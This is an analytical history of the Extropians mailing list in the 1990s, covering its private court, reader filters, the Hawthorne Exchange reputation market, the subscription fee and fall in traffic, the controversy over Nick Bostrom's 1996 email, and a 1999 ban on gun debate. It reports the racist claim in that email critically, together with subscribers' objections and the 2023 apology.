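May did not accept that ownership settled such questions. The Cypherpunks had begun as a club. Hughes and Hugh Daniel had created the group's mailing list, but it ran on John Gilmore's machine, and Gilmore also paid for the connection, so it was unclear who owned the list. May preferred to call the operators caretakers. He had said only that compulsory signatures would be unwise, and he saw no need to prove that they were also unjust. Ownership of the Extropians' list had been similarly unclear while it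 ran on borrowed hardware.

### Did the court cause flames?

May's main criticism in 1994 was that the court caused the flames it was meant to prevent, and he blamed the code for dozens of them. One person would file charges, the other would file countercharges, and the judge would issue a warning. People would then argue about whether the warning was fair, and after that about the code. The complaints address could have kept a quarrel off the list, but people ended up discussing the proceedings on the list anyway.

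He also thought that a formal code encourages "law hacking", in which people with a grudge search for loopholes. In 1997 he added that off-topic messages had increased as subscribers probed the system's weaknesses, and that the flame wars had become more vicious.

May presented the link between the court and the fights as his own interpretation. Some of these fights would have happened without a court, because quarrelsome people both flame each other and file charges. But people could not have argued over whether a warning was fair if nobody had issued one, so the court caused at least those arguments.

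May half-seriously connected the loopholes with Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Cromwell joked that nobody had ever said a legal system had to be consistent. The analogy does fail there, because Gödel's result applies only to consistent systems. The list had loopholes because people had written the rules in everyday English, for cases they could foresee, and other people then looked for cases the rules didn't cover.

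Cromwell conceded the main charge at once, writing "All true." He said there had been a "shakeout", with huge debates over whether the system was fair and objective, but he thought this stage was over. Members had rarely used the court since Donald's removal, he said, and things were fairly calm.

May preferred the Cypherpunks' approach of having hardly any rules. As far as he knew, that list had never expelled anybody, even L. Detweiler, a subscriber notorious for his flames, and "somehow the turkeys end up leaving". Cromwell replied that they caused a lot of angry argument first, and that he still had to sort through a large number of Detweiler's messages every day. For a list with simple software, he recommended removing troublemakers as a short-term solution. Cromwell was one of the private court's managers, and his advice suggests that its trials had worn down his patience. For the Extropians,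 however, he and Shapiro wanted to go "beyond the idea of PPLs" with software that would let each reader filter out what he disliked.

### What calmed the list

Cromwell wrote that everything had settled down "since the commercialization of the list and since the big players have left", and did not credit the court. By commercialisation he meant the subscription fee. A Cypherpunks reader who signed as Nathan immediately suggested that the fee deserved at least as much credit as any clever software. He offered to run a list that cost $10,000 a year, and predicted that it would have very few debates about whether the system was fair. He said he would hesitate to pay even two cents to give his opinion.

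Nathan's joke shows why silence is poor evidence. A list can go quiet because its members accept the court, because the people who objected have left, or because objecting costs money. The official statistics that Wilson forwarded in June 1994 are consistent with all three explanations. Traffic averaged a little over three messages a day, at least 97 per cent below the range that Cromwell gave for the busy period, and the busiest day had seven messages. Eighteen of the 21 people who posted wrote only once, so there was little of the back-and-forth that a flame war requires.

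The departures could explain much of that drop. If a handful of people sent most of the messages, their leaving would cut the volume by more than half, and the replies they provoked would disappear too. But the departures can't easily explain why the other subscribers, who had presumably been sending dozens of messages a day between them, also fell nearly silent. The fee is the more likely reason.

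Showing that the court made a difference would require counting insults per hundred messages each month and comparing the counts with the dates of the trials, the fee and the departures. If the court worked, the rate should have started to fall while May and Metzger were still posting and before anyone had to pay the fee. Subscribers who received a warning should also have become more civil afterwards, compared with equally rude subscribers whom nobody had accused. A drop in the number of flames alone would prove little, because everything else on the list had dropped too.

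Nobody can make that count now, because the public archive does not cover those months. The closest substitute is what the two men said about the time when the court was running and the heavy posters were still on the list. May said that during his last several months there, up to January 1994, the system caused many more problems than it solved. Cromwell, who managed the court and had every reason to defend it, agreed that there had been huge debates and said the calm came after the big players had left. Going by both accounts, the court did not bring peace while the people it was supposed to restrain were still there.

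Cromwell's idea of a shakeout may still be right. Any new court has to decide what its rules mean, so the early cases are bound to cause the most argument. Once there are precedents, people know what they can get away with and have less to fight about. But testing this would have required a second year with the same subscribers. The court may also have calmed the list unintentionally, by making it so tiresome that the most argumentative members left, though May did not say that this was why he went.

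The Cypherpunks list is a rough comparison. It had no court and no fee, and May was an active poster there in 1994. He reported that flames were rare, which suggests that a heavy poster could behave tolerably without a judge. Cromwell's complaints about Detweiler suggest the opposite, and the two lists differed in their subjects and members, so this is weak evidence.

ExI dropped the fee in 1995, which provided another test of the code. Newcomers joined, and by January 1997 May had heard that traffic was back to about 40 messages a day. The code was still in the welcome message, so if it had been keeping the peace, the list should have stayed civil as it grew again. Mike C.'s April reminder of the rules hints that it did not, although he may have been objecting to long quotations as much as to insults.

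May wanted someone still on the Extropians list to write a proper article about the experiments, and thought it would be good enough to publish. Two years later, Newstrom asked the list whether anyone remembered what had happened to the experiments.

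## Reader filters, a reputation market and the subscription fee

While subscribers were still filing charges against each other, Cromwell and Shapiro were writing software that would let each reader hide messages from people who annoyed him. This might make most of the charges unnecessary, because nobody would have to decide whom to silence for the whole list.

### Filters

Cromwell told the Cypherpunks in September 1993 that he had written the program from scratch, keeping little of Metzger's earlier software beyond the message header format. In the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July, a subscriber quoted Shapiro's plan to move people over in batches of 30 or 40 a day, starting on 9 August.

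The filter ran on the list's own machine, so unwanted messages never reached the reader's mailbox. Each subscriber had an "agent", a part of the program that checked every new message against that person's settings before mailing it. To stop hearing from somebody, a subscriber sent the command "::exclude user" with that person's address. A similar command hid a whole thread. Other subscribers still received the messages. *Future of the list* (Hawk, 1993), which Shapiro wrote under the name Hawk, described a more drastic setting, in which a reader excluded everything and then let in only what he chose.

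According to Cromwell (1994), in *mailing list software*, the program sent each reader a nightly list of the messages their filter had held back, and the reader could request any of them. It cut off messages longer than about 50,000 characters and stored the full text for anyone who wanted it. It could also block an address for the whole list, so the managers kept their own powers.

Filters had an obvious appeal for people who disliked moderators. A moderator has to apply one standard to everybody, but a reader can filter posts without any standard. A reader tired of hearing about bearings could hide James Donald's posts without wronging him or owing him a hearing. Filters also fitted the economics that Extropians admired, because they let individuals allocate their own attention. Reason describes a similar proposal from the 1980s, in which Drexler and the programmer Mark Miller suggested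 that computers on a network rent out spare processing time to the highest bidder, with no central operator.

But a filter does little to help the person under attack, since everyone else can still read the insult. He will also see it in other people's replies unless he hides the whole thread.

In September 1994, Cromwell reported from the logs that most people who used the filters had excluded everything. Every twelve hours or so, they looked over the list of held-back messages and requested the threads that interested them. This was a sensible way to cope with the volume of mail, but it had little to do with flames. Cromwell himself hid only a few people and threads, and deleted the rest by hand.

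Cromwell was answering a critic who had tried the filters and found them not worth the effort. The critic calculated that hiding a tenth of the traffic would spare him five to ten messages a day. He could delete each one with a single key after looking at it for two to five seconds, so filtering would save him at most 50 seconds a day. Writing a correctly formatted command took more effort than that. Cromwell agreed that this was a known problem and promised that the commercial version he and Shapiro were planning would fix it. He doubted that filtering would work well until computers could partly understand language.

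### Quotas and digital postage

Filters saved readers time but did not discourage people from posting. May recalled attempts to impose quotas on how many messages one person could post, and Cromwell's account of the Donald forgery mentions a daily limit, so some version probably came into force. May considered both the quotas and the systems for rating posters and their posts well-meant "cures that were worse than the problem". A quota limits volume, but it treats an author's best and worst messages alike, and it stops a person with a lot to say even when people want to read it.

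Cromwell outlined a more ambitious proposal in September 1993. Each subscriber would pay $5 to $10 a year and receive an account containing electronic money. Subscribers would use it to pay postage on each message they sent, along with separate charges for the filters and other special functions. They could also trade the money among themselves. Some form of the anonymous digital cash invented by the cryptographer David Chaum would prevent the list's managers from seeing who paid whom. The money would also work on any other list that adopted the software.

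Charging postage for each message came closer than anything else the Extropians tried or considered to addressing the cause of the trouble, which is that a writer uses up other people's time without paying for it. It also improves on a quota, since a quiet subscriber could sell his unused postage to a talkative one. But the price would have been hard to set, because a stamp that reflected all the reading time a message took would have stopped nearly everyone from writing, while a stamp of a cent or two would have stopped only those who hardly wrote anyway. The money would also have gone to ExI or whoever sold the stamp, not to the readers whose time the message took.

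Cromwell called the plan only an idea "on the table", though parts of it were built. His January 1994 feature list includes accounts and automated billing but not digital cash.

### The Hawthorne Exchange

Cromwell expected subscribers to trade their postage money on the Hawthorne Exchange (HEx), an existing market that Brian Hawthorne, a software engineer, ran by email. It dealt in shares of reputations, priced in a play currency called thornes. A person registered a symbol and issued shares, usually 10,000, and other subscribers made offers. The exchange posted a price report to the list every night.

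The report in the *Extropians Digest* of 9 August 1993 lists shares in subscribers such as May, More and Finney, in the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in the cryonics company Alcor, and in artificial intelligence. Drexler's shares had last sold at 2 thornes and More's at 0.75. Shares in private law and in God had both last sold at 0.1 thornes. May remembered that people could also trade in specific claims about the future.

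Each price was supposed to show how highly subscribers regarded a person or idea. If the market had worked, a newcomer facing dozens of messages a day could have used the prices to decide whose to read. Cromwell later pointed out that people could connect a reputation system to his software and, for example, hide everyone below a certain rating.

Finney explained in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July why he thought the reputation market would not work. Prices would match reputations only as long as everybody expected them to. People would then buy shares in those they admired and sell shares in those they didn't, making the expectation come true. But nothing outside the market tied prices to reputations. Once some prices drifted, investors would start following prices instead of reputations, causing prices to drift further until they no longer reflected reputations at all.

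Some subscribers evidently thought that ordinary money also rests only on shared belief, so thornes might do as well as dollars. Finney disagreed, because a bank that has issued a mortgage must hand over the title to a house in return for enough dollars, whether or not it still wants dollars, while nobody had to hand over anything for a thorne. Cromwell's postage would have partly met this objection by letting people use the play money to send mail, but it would not have tied the price of a share in Finney to what anybody thought of him.

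The prices support his view. On 26 July the exchange reported that Finney's own shares had last sold for 10 thornes. Two weeks later it gave the last sale as 0.75, though both reports showed a standing offer to buy at 2. The list's opinion of him is unlikely to have changed that much. Cromwell's shares had a buyer at 1 thorne and a seller at 999. Shares in the exchange itself made up about 80 per cent of the market's total value.

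Subscribers had noticed the problem by the middle of July. In an Extropy Institute digest sent out on the 16th, Szabo complained that several shares were selling for over 1,000 times their worth and that prices reflected skill at price-fixing. Metzger guessed that Szabo meant him and denied manipulating anything. He thought the trouble was that most people held on to nearly all of their own shares, so there were few real trades. Of the million shares he himself had issued, only 66 were in circulation, at a last price of 25 thornes.

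Heath Goebel admitted that he and his brother had pushed up their own prices, but he defended this as a demonstration, arguing that people would have ignored a mere warning. Hawthorne replied that he had drafted new regulations before the brothers' trades, and that they had been open with him about what they were doing. Craig Presson preferred to treat HEx as an experiment and said he would rather not evolve a Securities and Exchange Commission. Seven of the 23 messages in that digest, which went to everybody on the list, were about the new regulations.

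### How May cornered himself

May manipulated the market more thoroughly than the Goebels. He used his initial allowance of thornes to bid up shares in himself, then paid $15 in real money for the holdings of a subscriber who had no interest in using them. That gave him "a _lot_ of thornes", which he spent on more shares, and their prices rose too. When he left the list in January 1994, he had the largest portfolio on the exchange. He took this as evidence that such markets have little to do with reality.

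He did not say how many thornes he got. Moneyness' *The bootstrapping of Thorne, Magic Money, and Cyberbucks* (2017) puts the exchange rate somewhere between 100 and 1,000 thornes to the dollar, so $15 would have bought roughly 1,500 to 15,000 thornes. In August 1993 all the May shares in circulation had a listed value of 3,000 thornes.

An invented example shows how so little money could raise a reported value so much. Suppose that 100 of Ann's shares are in circulation and that they last sold at 1 thorne. Their owners offer 20 of them at 1 thorne, another 20 at 2, and a single share at 5. Ann buys all 41 for 20 + 40 + 5 = 65 thornes. The exchange multiplies the new last price, 5, by the 59 shares still in circulation and reports a value of 295, up from 100, even though nobody's opinion of Ann has changed.

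Suppose that other people have 2,000 of her shares for sale at prices between 1 and 1.10 thornes. Ann would have to spend at least 2,000 thornes to push the price above 1.10. Large markets are harder to move for this reason, and because strangers will sell when they think a price is too high. HEx had few strangers and hardly any sellers.

Having more traders would have raised the cost of manipulation, but it would not have answered Finney's objection. Someone who buys shares in a claim about the future can wait until the claim proves true or false, and collect if the exchange pays out on the result. A reputation has no such settlement date, so a trader who correctly sees that Ann's price is too high has no assurance that it will ever fall. A single number also can't show that a person is reliable on physics and hopeless on politics, a limitation that May remembered people discussing at length.

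People did use HEx's thornes as a toy currency for a while. According to Moneyness, they sold old books and copies of papers on digital cash for thornes, and made bets in them. Szabo offered a newsletter of market tips for 100 thornes an issue, or between ten cents and a dollar at the rates above. The exchange closed at some point in 1994, by which time the list where its traders met had nearly fallen silent. Moneyness treats the closure as proof that Finney was right, but it isn't quite proof, because a sound market would probably have closed too.

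### The fee

In mid-July 1993 the list still used the Free Software Foundation's machine, but by the end of the month it depended on Panix, a commercial service. ExI now had to pay for computer time, disk space and mail.

Filtering added to the bill. Cromwell estimated that his program needed five to eight seconds of computer time per message. At 50 messages a day, that is about four to seven minutes daily, and he said the Extropians' real usage was much higher because they ran several agents. May later wrote that ExI introduced the subscription fee partly to pay for these services. He was probably right, though moving from a free machine to a commercial one would have cost money even without filters.

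Cromwell's fee of $5 to $10 a year was not large, but a yearly fee is a poor way to reduce noise. Someone who reads quietly and posts twice a year pays as much as someone who posts ten times a day and gets less for it, so the quiet subscriber is more likely to leave. Postage charged on each message would have fallen most heavily on the frequent posters. May had already left the list, but he believed from what friends who stayed had told him that the fee had greatly reduced membership.

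### How far traffic fell

No continuous count of messages survives for these years, and the available figures differ a good deal in quality.

| Period | Messages a day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Busy period, date uncertain | 150 to 300 | Cromwell's recollection in May 1994 |
| July 1993 | about 45 | An estimate from the size and numbering of the digests |
| January 1994 | 50 | Cromwell, who ran the software |
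| Late May to early June 1994 | 2 to 3.4 | Official statistics forwarded by Wilson |
| January 1996 | under 1 | May, from hearsay |
| January 1997 | about 40 | May, from hearsay |

The claim of hundreds of messages a day is the least reliable figure for the busy years. Cromwell made it from memory while defending the list's court. A few months earlier, he had mentioned an average of 50 in passing, to explain how much computer time the program used. His software kept weekly statistics, so he was in a position to know. Daily traffic varied, and the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August 1993 contains 14 messages from nearly all of a Saturday, including one in which Stanton McCandlish complained that the traffic was "getting really huge".

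The official 1994 statistics are slightly inconsistent, because their heading covers the twelve days from 23 May to 3 June but their averages divide by seven. The 24 messages therefore came at a rate of either 2 or 3.4 a day. The period included the Memorial Day holiday, but that doesn't explain a drop of more than 90 per cent since January. Max More wrote 18 per cent of the text.

May's two later figures are second-hand. He gave the one for 1996 while arguing about how lists die, and a nearly dead list supported his argument.

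### Why it fell

If Cromwell's January figure is right, traffic was about the same at the start of 1994 as in the previous July, and almost all of the collapse happened in the next five months. The court and the reputation market were both already running in the summer of 1993, and people kept writing. This delay counts against the theory that the rules directly caused the collapse, though they may have worn down individual subscribers until they left.

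The departures fit the dates better. May left in January 1994, and Metzger had also left by early 1994. May wrote only that they left "for our own reasons" and declined to go into the history. His criticisms of the court and the market may suggest a motive, but he never said he left because of them. When Wilson forwarded the statistics that June, he teased May about how quiet the list had become without him.

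It is less clear that two people could account for so much. The three digests of 26 July, 1 August and 9 August 1993 contain 45 messages, of which Metzger wrote one and May none, so other subscribers could keep a conversation going largely without them. The sample is small, though, and either man may have been busy or away that fortnight. Both also provoked replies, which a count of their own messages leaves out, and Cromwell's phrase "the big players" may cover more people than these two.

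The fee probably also began at about the right time. It was only a proposal in September 1993, but by January 1994 Cromwell's program could send out bills, and in May he spoke of the list's "commercialization" as something that had already happened. Unlike the departures, a fee would have affected every subscriber directly.

May had also heard that the Extropians were putting more of their energy into their magazine, *Extropy*. This seems a minor factor at most. The magazine was older than the list, and it published a seven-page article by Finney on digital cash in early 1993, when the list was busy. Writing an article might keep a few people from posting for a month, but dozens of others would still be chatting.

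The fee is therefore the best single explanation for the fall, and the departures made it worse. But the fee does not explain why the silence lasted. If May's information was current, the list was still nearly silent in January 1996, months after ExI had stopped charging. May's idea of a critical mass explains this. People write to a list because they expect others to answer, so once enough members have left, the rest have no reason to start again even if the fee is removed. May heard that the list was busy again by January 1997.

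When ExI dropped the fee, it also replaced Cromwell's program with Majordomo, a simpler one that lacked the filters, so readers did not have them when the new traffic arrived. In March 1999, *More on message filtering*, a message to the list, proposed supplementing the existing service with optional filters for individual readers.

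## Nick Bostrom's 1996 message and the tolerance of offensive speech

In August 1996, Nick Bostrom, then a student in London and later the author of *Superintelligence*, sent the list a message that used a racist claim and a racial slur as examples in a discussion of blunt speech. He signed it Niklas Bostrom. The list had no filters, so every subscriber received the message. Newspapers wrote about it 26 years later.

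### How the thread began

That month More was urging subscribers to join a debate about Extropian ideas on the website HotWired. David Musick told the site's readers that they could keep their limitations if they wished, but "ultimately, they will cost you your existence". Douglas Houts complained on the list that this sounded threatening and would put off people who might have changed their minds. More agreed. He said he understood what Musick meant, but outsiders were calling the Extropians a cult again and he would have to write a reply.

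Musick answered on 21 August that he had given offence on purpose. His father often used the method on him, first provoking him and then calmly answering his angry objections until the idea made sense. Musick argued that an offended person cares about the discussion and thinks hard while looking for flaws. He had planned to follow up with nicer posts.

The next day, Musick (1996) explained in *Offending People's Minds* what kind of offence he meant. He wanted to state ideas with "no sugar coating", so that the idea itself offended listeners and made them think about it. He opposed insulting people personally or ridiculing their beliefs, because that closes their minds. ExI's rules similarly forbade insults but did not mention offensive ideas.

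Sarah Marr, another subscriber, doubted that causing offence helped persuade anybody. She argued that people who can treat a blunt statement as an intellectual challenge would have listened to a sound argument anyway, and that everyone else gets upset and stops listening. She allowed that a few people might fall in between, but thought that clear, inoffensive argument would eventually persuade them too. Musick's father is a weak counterexample, because his son would still be there for the calm second half of the conversation, whereas a stranger on a website can leave after the first insult.

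### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom joined in to warn Musick. He said he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of talking, and that the more repugnant a statement sounded, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was "logically correct". As an example, he gave the claim that Black people are more stupid than white people, and wrote that he liked this sentence and thought it was true.

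Bostrom had recently begun to think, however, that he would not get far with most people by talking so bluntly. They would conclude that he disliked Black people and thought it fair to treat them badly, which he denied. He said he meant only that, from what he had read, Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and that IQ corresponds closely to what people mean by "smart" and "stupid". He added that he might be wrong about the facts. Most people, he wrote, would instead hear a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out using a slur. He thought that he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might work badly on people "out there". He called it laudable to get people used to "the offensiveness of truth", but told Musick to expect "some personal damage".

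Bostrom gave cautious advice but used an incautious example, which also fails his own test of being logically correct. A claim about averages is not a claim about any particular person, and two groups with different averages can overlap almost completely. The sentence he liked does not mention averages, and calling people "stupid" normally judges them rather than reporting their test scores. A gap in test scores also does not show that people were born with different abilities.

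The archive dates the message 24 August, but two of the replies are dated 23 August, so Bostrom's computer clock was probably a day fast. If he had written the message before the public archive opened that July, it would have survived only in private mailboxes, if at all.

### How subscribers answered

Fred Moulton replied without naming Bostrom or repeating the slur. He said that offering the sentence as an example of a "truth" was confusing at best, and suggested that people who wanted examples of offensive truths should pick ones about themselves.

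Marr thought Bostrom's position contradicted itself, because a speaker who prefers a statement for being repugnant is aiming at people's feelings and so is not being objective. She also considered the word "stupid" far too loaded for a neutral statement of fact.

Bostrom answered that "stupid" might lose its emotional charge if people used it as though it had none. Marr replied that gay people had reclaimed "queer" because they used it of themselves, and that nobody could do this on another group's behalf. Sunah Cherwin evidently asked Bostrom why he didn't choose a more precise word. Her message has not turned up, but Bostrom quoted a line of it on 26 August. He replied that emotionally charged words were replacing arguments in public debate, and that he would hate to reward this by giving up "the most expressive part of my language". This is hard to reconcile with his other defence, because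 "stupid" would lose that expressiveness if it became neutral.

He also hoped that an educator could teach people to tell his two example sentences apart. Marr thought it was quite reasonable to connect them, because "stupid" still expressed contempt and any group described that way would feel insulted.

On 30 August Bostrom tried once more, asking Marr or another critic to imagine a group made up of that critic, Bostrom himself and everybody with an IQ below 85. He wrote that they could both admit this group was stupid without feeling any worse. He also wondered whether his reader had taken the original sentence to be about all Black people. Eric Watt Forste replied that this was exactly the problem. Anyone who wanted to discuss such statistics without the emotional baggage would have to speak "very, very carefully at all times", and he doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.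 Bostrom's invented group also differs from a race in that belonging to it has no consequences, since no employer or landlord has ever treated anyone as a member of it.

These replies were all critical, but mostly of tactics and wording. Moulton came closest to disputing the claim itself. None of the respondents asked Bostrom what he had read, although *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and class, had recently set off a public row over race and IQ. They also didn't ask ExI to act against him.

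### The apology and the investigation

By January 2023 Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute. He had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, so he republished the message himself, under an apology dated 9 January and titled *Apology for an Old Email*. He called the message disgusting and the slur repulsive, and wrote that he repudiated it completely. He said he had already apologised in 1996, within 24 hours.

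That earlier apology has not turned up in the archive either. In messages from later that week he still defended the first sentence, so if he did apologise, it was probably for the slur. His defence also makes it hard to accept his statement that the message did not accurately represent his views "then or now", since in 1996 he wrote that he thought the claim was true and explained what he meant by it. The statement is more plausible if he was referring to the hatred in the second sentence, which he had disowned from the start.

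Bostrom also set out his present views in the apology. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability, and he listed charities he had supported. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and he left the question to people who knew more. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening.

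The press soon covered the story in reports such as The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom Oxford Philosopher Admits Writing Racist N Word Email*. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the message with an older complaint that it was eugenicist of Bostrom to worry about "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less gifted people have more children. That complaint may be why he brought up eugenics, which the 1996 message did not mention.

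Much of the argument took place on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that Bostrom had strongly influenced. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, Habiba Banu wrote that the message was offensive even by the standards of the 1990s. She also thought its claim was wrong, because culture affects IQ scores and environment explains differences in attainment much better. She added that Bostrom had ignored what earlier believers in such ideas had done with them, including about 60,000 sterilisations in the United States. She called the apology cowardly for dwelling on the message's age, on what other people had posted and on the risk of smears.

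The blogger titotal argued in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things* that readers should judge an apology by whether it works as one, regardless of whether its science is accurate. By that standard, he thought Bostrom's apology was among the worst he had seen. Others on the forum defended Bostrom. One commenter, who described himself as Black and Nigerian, said his opinion of Bostrom had risen slightly because Bostrom had not pretended to hold more acceptable views than he did.

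Oxford opened an investigation and, as EdCentral reported, condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. He later added the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, to his apology page. In the lines he quotes, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the extract, and it omits text in the middle, but the finding is clear. It is about his views in 2023 and does not excuse what he wrote as a student.

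### Insulting a person and insulting a group

Bostrom's description of the list as unmoderated, which the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell repeated, is only partly true. Nobody approved messages in advance, but ExI could punish people for what they posted. However, ExI had aimed its rule against insults at quarrels between subscribers, and Bostrom had not attacked any subscriber by name.

If Ann calls Ben stupid, the list learns little except that Ann is angry, and Ben will want to answer. A claim about the world is treated differently because other people can check it, however unpleasant it is. But a claim that Ben's whole race is stupid is both an insult and a claim about the world. Anyone who believes it will think less of Ben before he has written a word, and he can hardly answer it as he would a personal insult, because evidence of his own intelligence does not refute a claim about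 a group.

Some subscribers held listeners entirely responsible for tolerating offensive speech. One wrote in January 1997 that tolerance is "the obligation of listeners, not speakers" and that rational minds cannot be offended. Another subscriber replied that everyone is irrational sometimes and that some deference to an audience is simply polite.

Lee Corbin made a better case in August 2001, after a subscriber named Miriam said she was disappointed to find a racist thread on the list. Corbin called it a discussion of racism and a welcome challenge. If Extropians could not handle uncomfortable ideas, he asked, how could they expect outsiders to deal with cloning, immortality or uploading (copying a mind into a computer)? Even if an offensive claim was entirely wrong, he thought people should refute it openly instead of leaving it to fester. He was also suspicious of readers who filtered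 out such messages, though he accepted that many had good reasons.

This defence has force on a list whose own ideas struck most people as repugnant, but it depends on somebody doing the testing. The known replies to Bostrom from 1996 contain no evidence about race and intelligence on either side. Corbin congratulated Miriam for having once tried to reason an acquaintance out of the same belief, though no amount of explanation had worked.

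The main objection to tolerating such claims is that it drives some people away. The forum post *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* warned that people would ask whether a movement was for "people like them" if its leaders seemed to hold such views. A commenter on *A general comment on discussions of genetic group* added that a homogeneous group misses what would be obvious to people with other experiences. If so, tolerating the claim also weakens the testing that is supposed to justify tolerating it, because the people most likely to notice its flaws are the first to leave.

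Demanding calm can have the same effect. When one participant in the 2023 debate advised angry people to wait a few hours before posting, Amber Dawn replied that some of them would never come back, leaving the discussion to people who minded less. A psychology professor strongly disagreed, writing that people could get just as emotional about animal suffering or nuclear war, and that the forum would be ruined if they did.

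Forste's advice suggests a compromise in which people may raise almost any claim but must state it carefully. Such a rule would have barred Bostrom's wording but still let him ask about test scores. It would not have satisfied Banu, who thought the history of such views made it reasonable to mistrust them even in polite language. But it would not have weakened the list's debates, since neither the word "stupid" nor the slur made the claim easier to test.

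### How much one message can show

Bostrom chose this message as the worst of his own contributions because somebody else was looking for the worst of everyone's. It is therefore almost no evidence of how often subscribers wrote such messages. Somebody could estimate that fairly by reading a random sample of the searchable archive and counting them.

The message is better evidence of what Bostrom thought the list would tolerate than of what it did tolerate. He expected many subscribers to appreciate his bluntness. The people known to have replied did not, though anyone who agreed with him had less reason to reply.

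Less than three weeks earlier, a subscriber had suggested adding a statement against racism to the Extropian Principles. Burch thought the Extropians shouldn't need one, but that it might protect them from hostile journalists. More, ExI's president, replied that racism should be obviously ludicrous to people who want individuals to control their own biology. He still doubted that the statement belonged in the Principles, which he wanted to keep short and positive. He also wrote that an accurate statement would need qualifications, because if a race and a culture coincided almost completely, and the culture had typical bad traits, some provisional suspicion of its members "might sometimes be reasonable". More evidently did not think of himself as prejudiced, but a reader from such a group could have found this remark as discouraging as anything in the later thread.

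It is unknown how many people it discouraged, because those who read these messages and quietly unsubscribed, or found them in the new public archive and decided not to join, left no message saying so.

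## The ban on discussing guns in June 1999

In the spring of 1999 a few subscribers argued about gun rights so persistently that others stopped reading the list. ExI banned the subject for two weeks in June, and its officers spent most of the first week deciding what to do about violations.

### The argument about guns

By late May the main thread had the subject line "Yeah, guns and guns and guns and guns". Eugene Leitl, a subscriber who wanted a moderated list, asked whether anybody was still listening. Yudkowsky, whose email signature included "Voting for Libertarians", replied on 28 May that nobody was, and that he had been deleting everything. He proposed banning discussion of guns and politics, except for brief announcements of bad laws, because Extropianism "is about ultratechnology, whether the Principles say so or not".

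Other subscribers thought politics belonged on the list. When Newstrom asked on 7 June whether flag burning was an Extropian issue, Lee Daniel Crocker answered that the Principles explicitly value self-ownership and spontaneous order. He wrote that people who cared only about technology had plenty of other groups, but an Extropian had to fight both death and taxes. Crocker had the better case under the Principles, and Yudkowsky more or less conceded this when he wrote "whether the Principles say so or not".

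The two most persistent debaters were Mike Lorrey, a member of the National Rifle Association, and Joe Dees. On 30 May Dees proposed a national register of people who may not buy guns. It would list anyone convicted of violence or domestic abuse and anyone whom a psychiatric review had found unfit, "AND NO OTHER NAMES". Lorrey held that the American Constitution allows no gun restrictions, so people who wanted one should first get an amendment passed.

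Burch also joined the argument, a week before he had to rule on the whole subject of guns. On 3 June he answered a subscriber named Dwayne, who had told Lorrey "Go bite me" and said that the idea of living in the United States terrified him. Burch assured Dwayne that most Americans never hear a gunshot outside a shooting range or a hunting trip, and added that Extropians should not fear liberty.

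An attempt to make peace also kept the argument going. On 4 June Mark Phillips sent a long, friendly message headed "META: Not another flamewar", in which he found merit in both Lorrey and Dees. Lorrey praised the message and replied to it in detail. On 7 June Dees responded to Lorrey, quoting his reply in full.

The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Lorrey supported the existing system for checking buyers against a database of banned people, and objected only that the government was also keeping records of lawful purchases, which Dees agreed it shouldn't do. They still disagreed about whether restrictions needed an amendment, and about who could safely judge a person mentally unfit. Lorrey feared that officials would use such judgments against people with unpopular opinions, while Dees trusted the existing procedures and their appeals. But Dees ended by demanding that Lorrey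 retract a "lie" about something Dees had supposedly said on divorce, a demand Lorrey could hardly leave unanswered.

### The ruling of 10 June

Late on 9 June, California time, More announced that Burch would issue a ruling "to curb this problem" and could suspend anyone who ignored it. Yudkowsky welcomed this within the hour, before Burch had published anything. He hoped that Burch would give reasons general enough for ExI to apply them quickly to other topics. As Extropian ideas became better known, he argued, more people would join without knowing the basics. He was glad to explain these to novices but not to argue about them, and he wanted "a definite (and enforced) limit on non-novel argument about the fundamentals". The 1996 welcome message had already discouraged such arguments but set no penalty for them.

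Dees replied 26 minutes later. He trusted that the "allegedly inviolable right" of violent criminals, children and the insane to own guns was not one of these basic tenets. If it was, he wrote, "count me out".

This was unfair to Lorrey, who supported background checks, but it pointed to a difficulty with Yudkowsky's proposal. To enforce a limit on arguing the fundamentals, ExI would have to decide what they were, and it could not do that without taking a side. If gun rights followed from self-ownership, Dees would break the rule whenever he proposed a restriction, while Lorrey would only be defending what Extropians already accepted. If Extropianism was about technology, both men would be off topic.

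Burch's ruling, about seven hours after Dees's message, avoided this problem. He objected to the "extreme number of postings" from a few people on one topic, and he silenced both sides equally. Guns would be off topic for two weeks from 12:01 am on Saturday 12 June. Anyone who started or continued a gun thread, or raised the subject in another thread, would lose their subscription for three months.

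In a personal note, Burch said he regretted the ban and hoped it would not set a precedent. He named Cincinnatus as his only guide. When a subscriber asked who Cincinnatus was, Lorrey explained that he was a Roman farmer who took supreme power in an emergency and resigned after 16 days. Yudkowsky had asked for a lasting framework, but Burch evidently wanted to give up his emergency powers as soon as he could.

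The ruling was even-handed but crude. The penalty was more than six times as long as the ban, and Burch made no exception for jokes or passing mentions. He did not say whether "guns" meant only the politics of gun ownership or anything to do with firearms.

### Newstrom's notices

The first possible violation came at 12:46 am California time on 12 June, when Raymond Van De Walker joked that he wanted a gun that shoots "ethical flechettes" (flechettes are small metal darts). Burch had set the ban to start at 12:01 am Pacific Standard Time, which is 1:01 am on California's clocks in June. Read literally, the ban began 15 minutes after the joke, though nobody is known to have raised this defence.

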